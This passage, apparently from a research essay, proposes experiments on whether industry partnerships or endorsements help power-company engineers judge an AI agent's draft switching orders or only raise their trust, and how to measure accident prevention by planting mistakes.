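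Jacovi and colleagues propose a test that researchers could adapt. It involves measuring people's trust in a system, changing how well the system works, and measuring their trust again. Warranted trust should rise or fall with the system's performance.

Researchers could test whether a partnership helps power company engineers judge an agent's work or only makes them trust it more. They would give the engineers draft orders from a good agent and from a version deliberately made worse. They would tell some engineers that a respected alliance had endorsed the agent, give others a partner's detailed account of how it fails, and give the rest neither. If the endorsement led engineers to approve more drafts from both versions, it would have raised trust without improving their judgement. The detailed account would have been useful if it helped engineers reject more faulty drafts without rejecting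 more good ones.

Finding out whether partnerships prevent accidents would take longer, because dangerous switching mistakes are rare. Engineers catch other mistakes more often, but comparing members' records of these with other companies' could mislead, as it can with cybersecurity exchanges. Researchers could compare them more fairly by planting the same number of mistakes at members and non-members, because they would then know how many there were to find.
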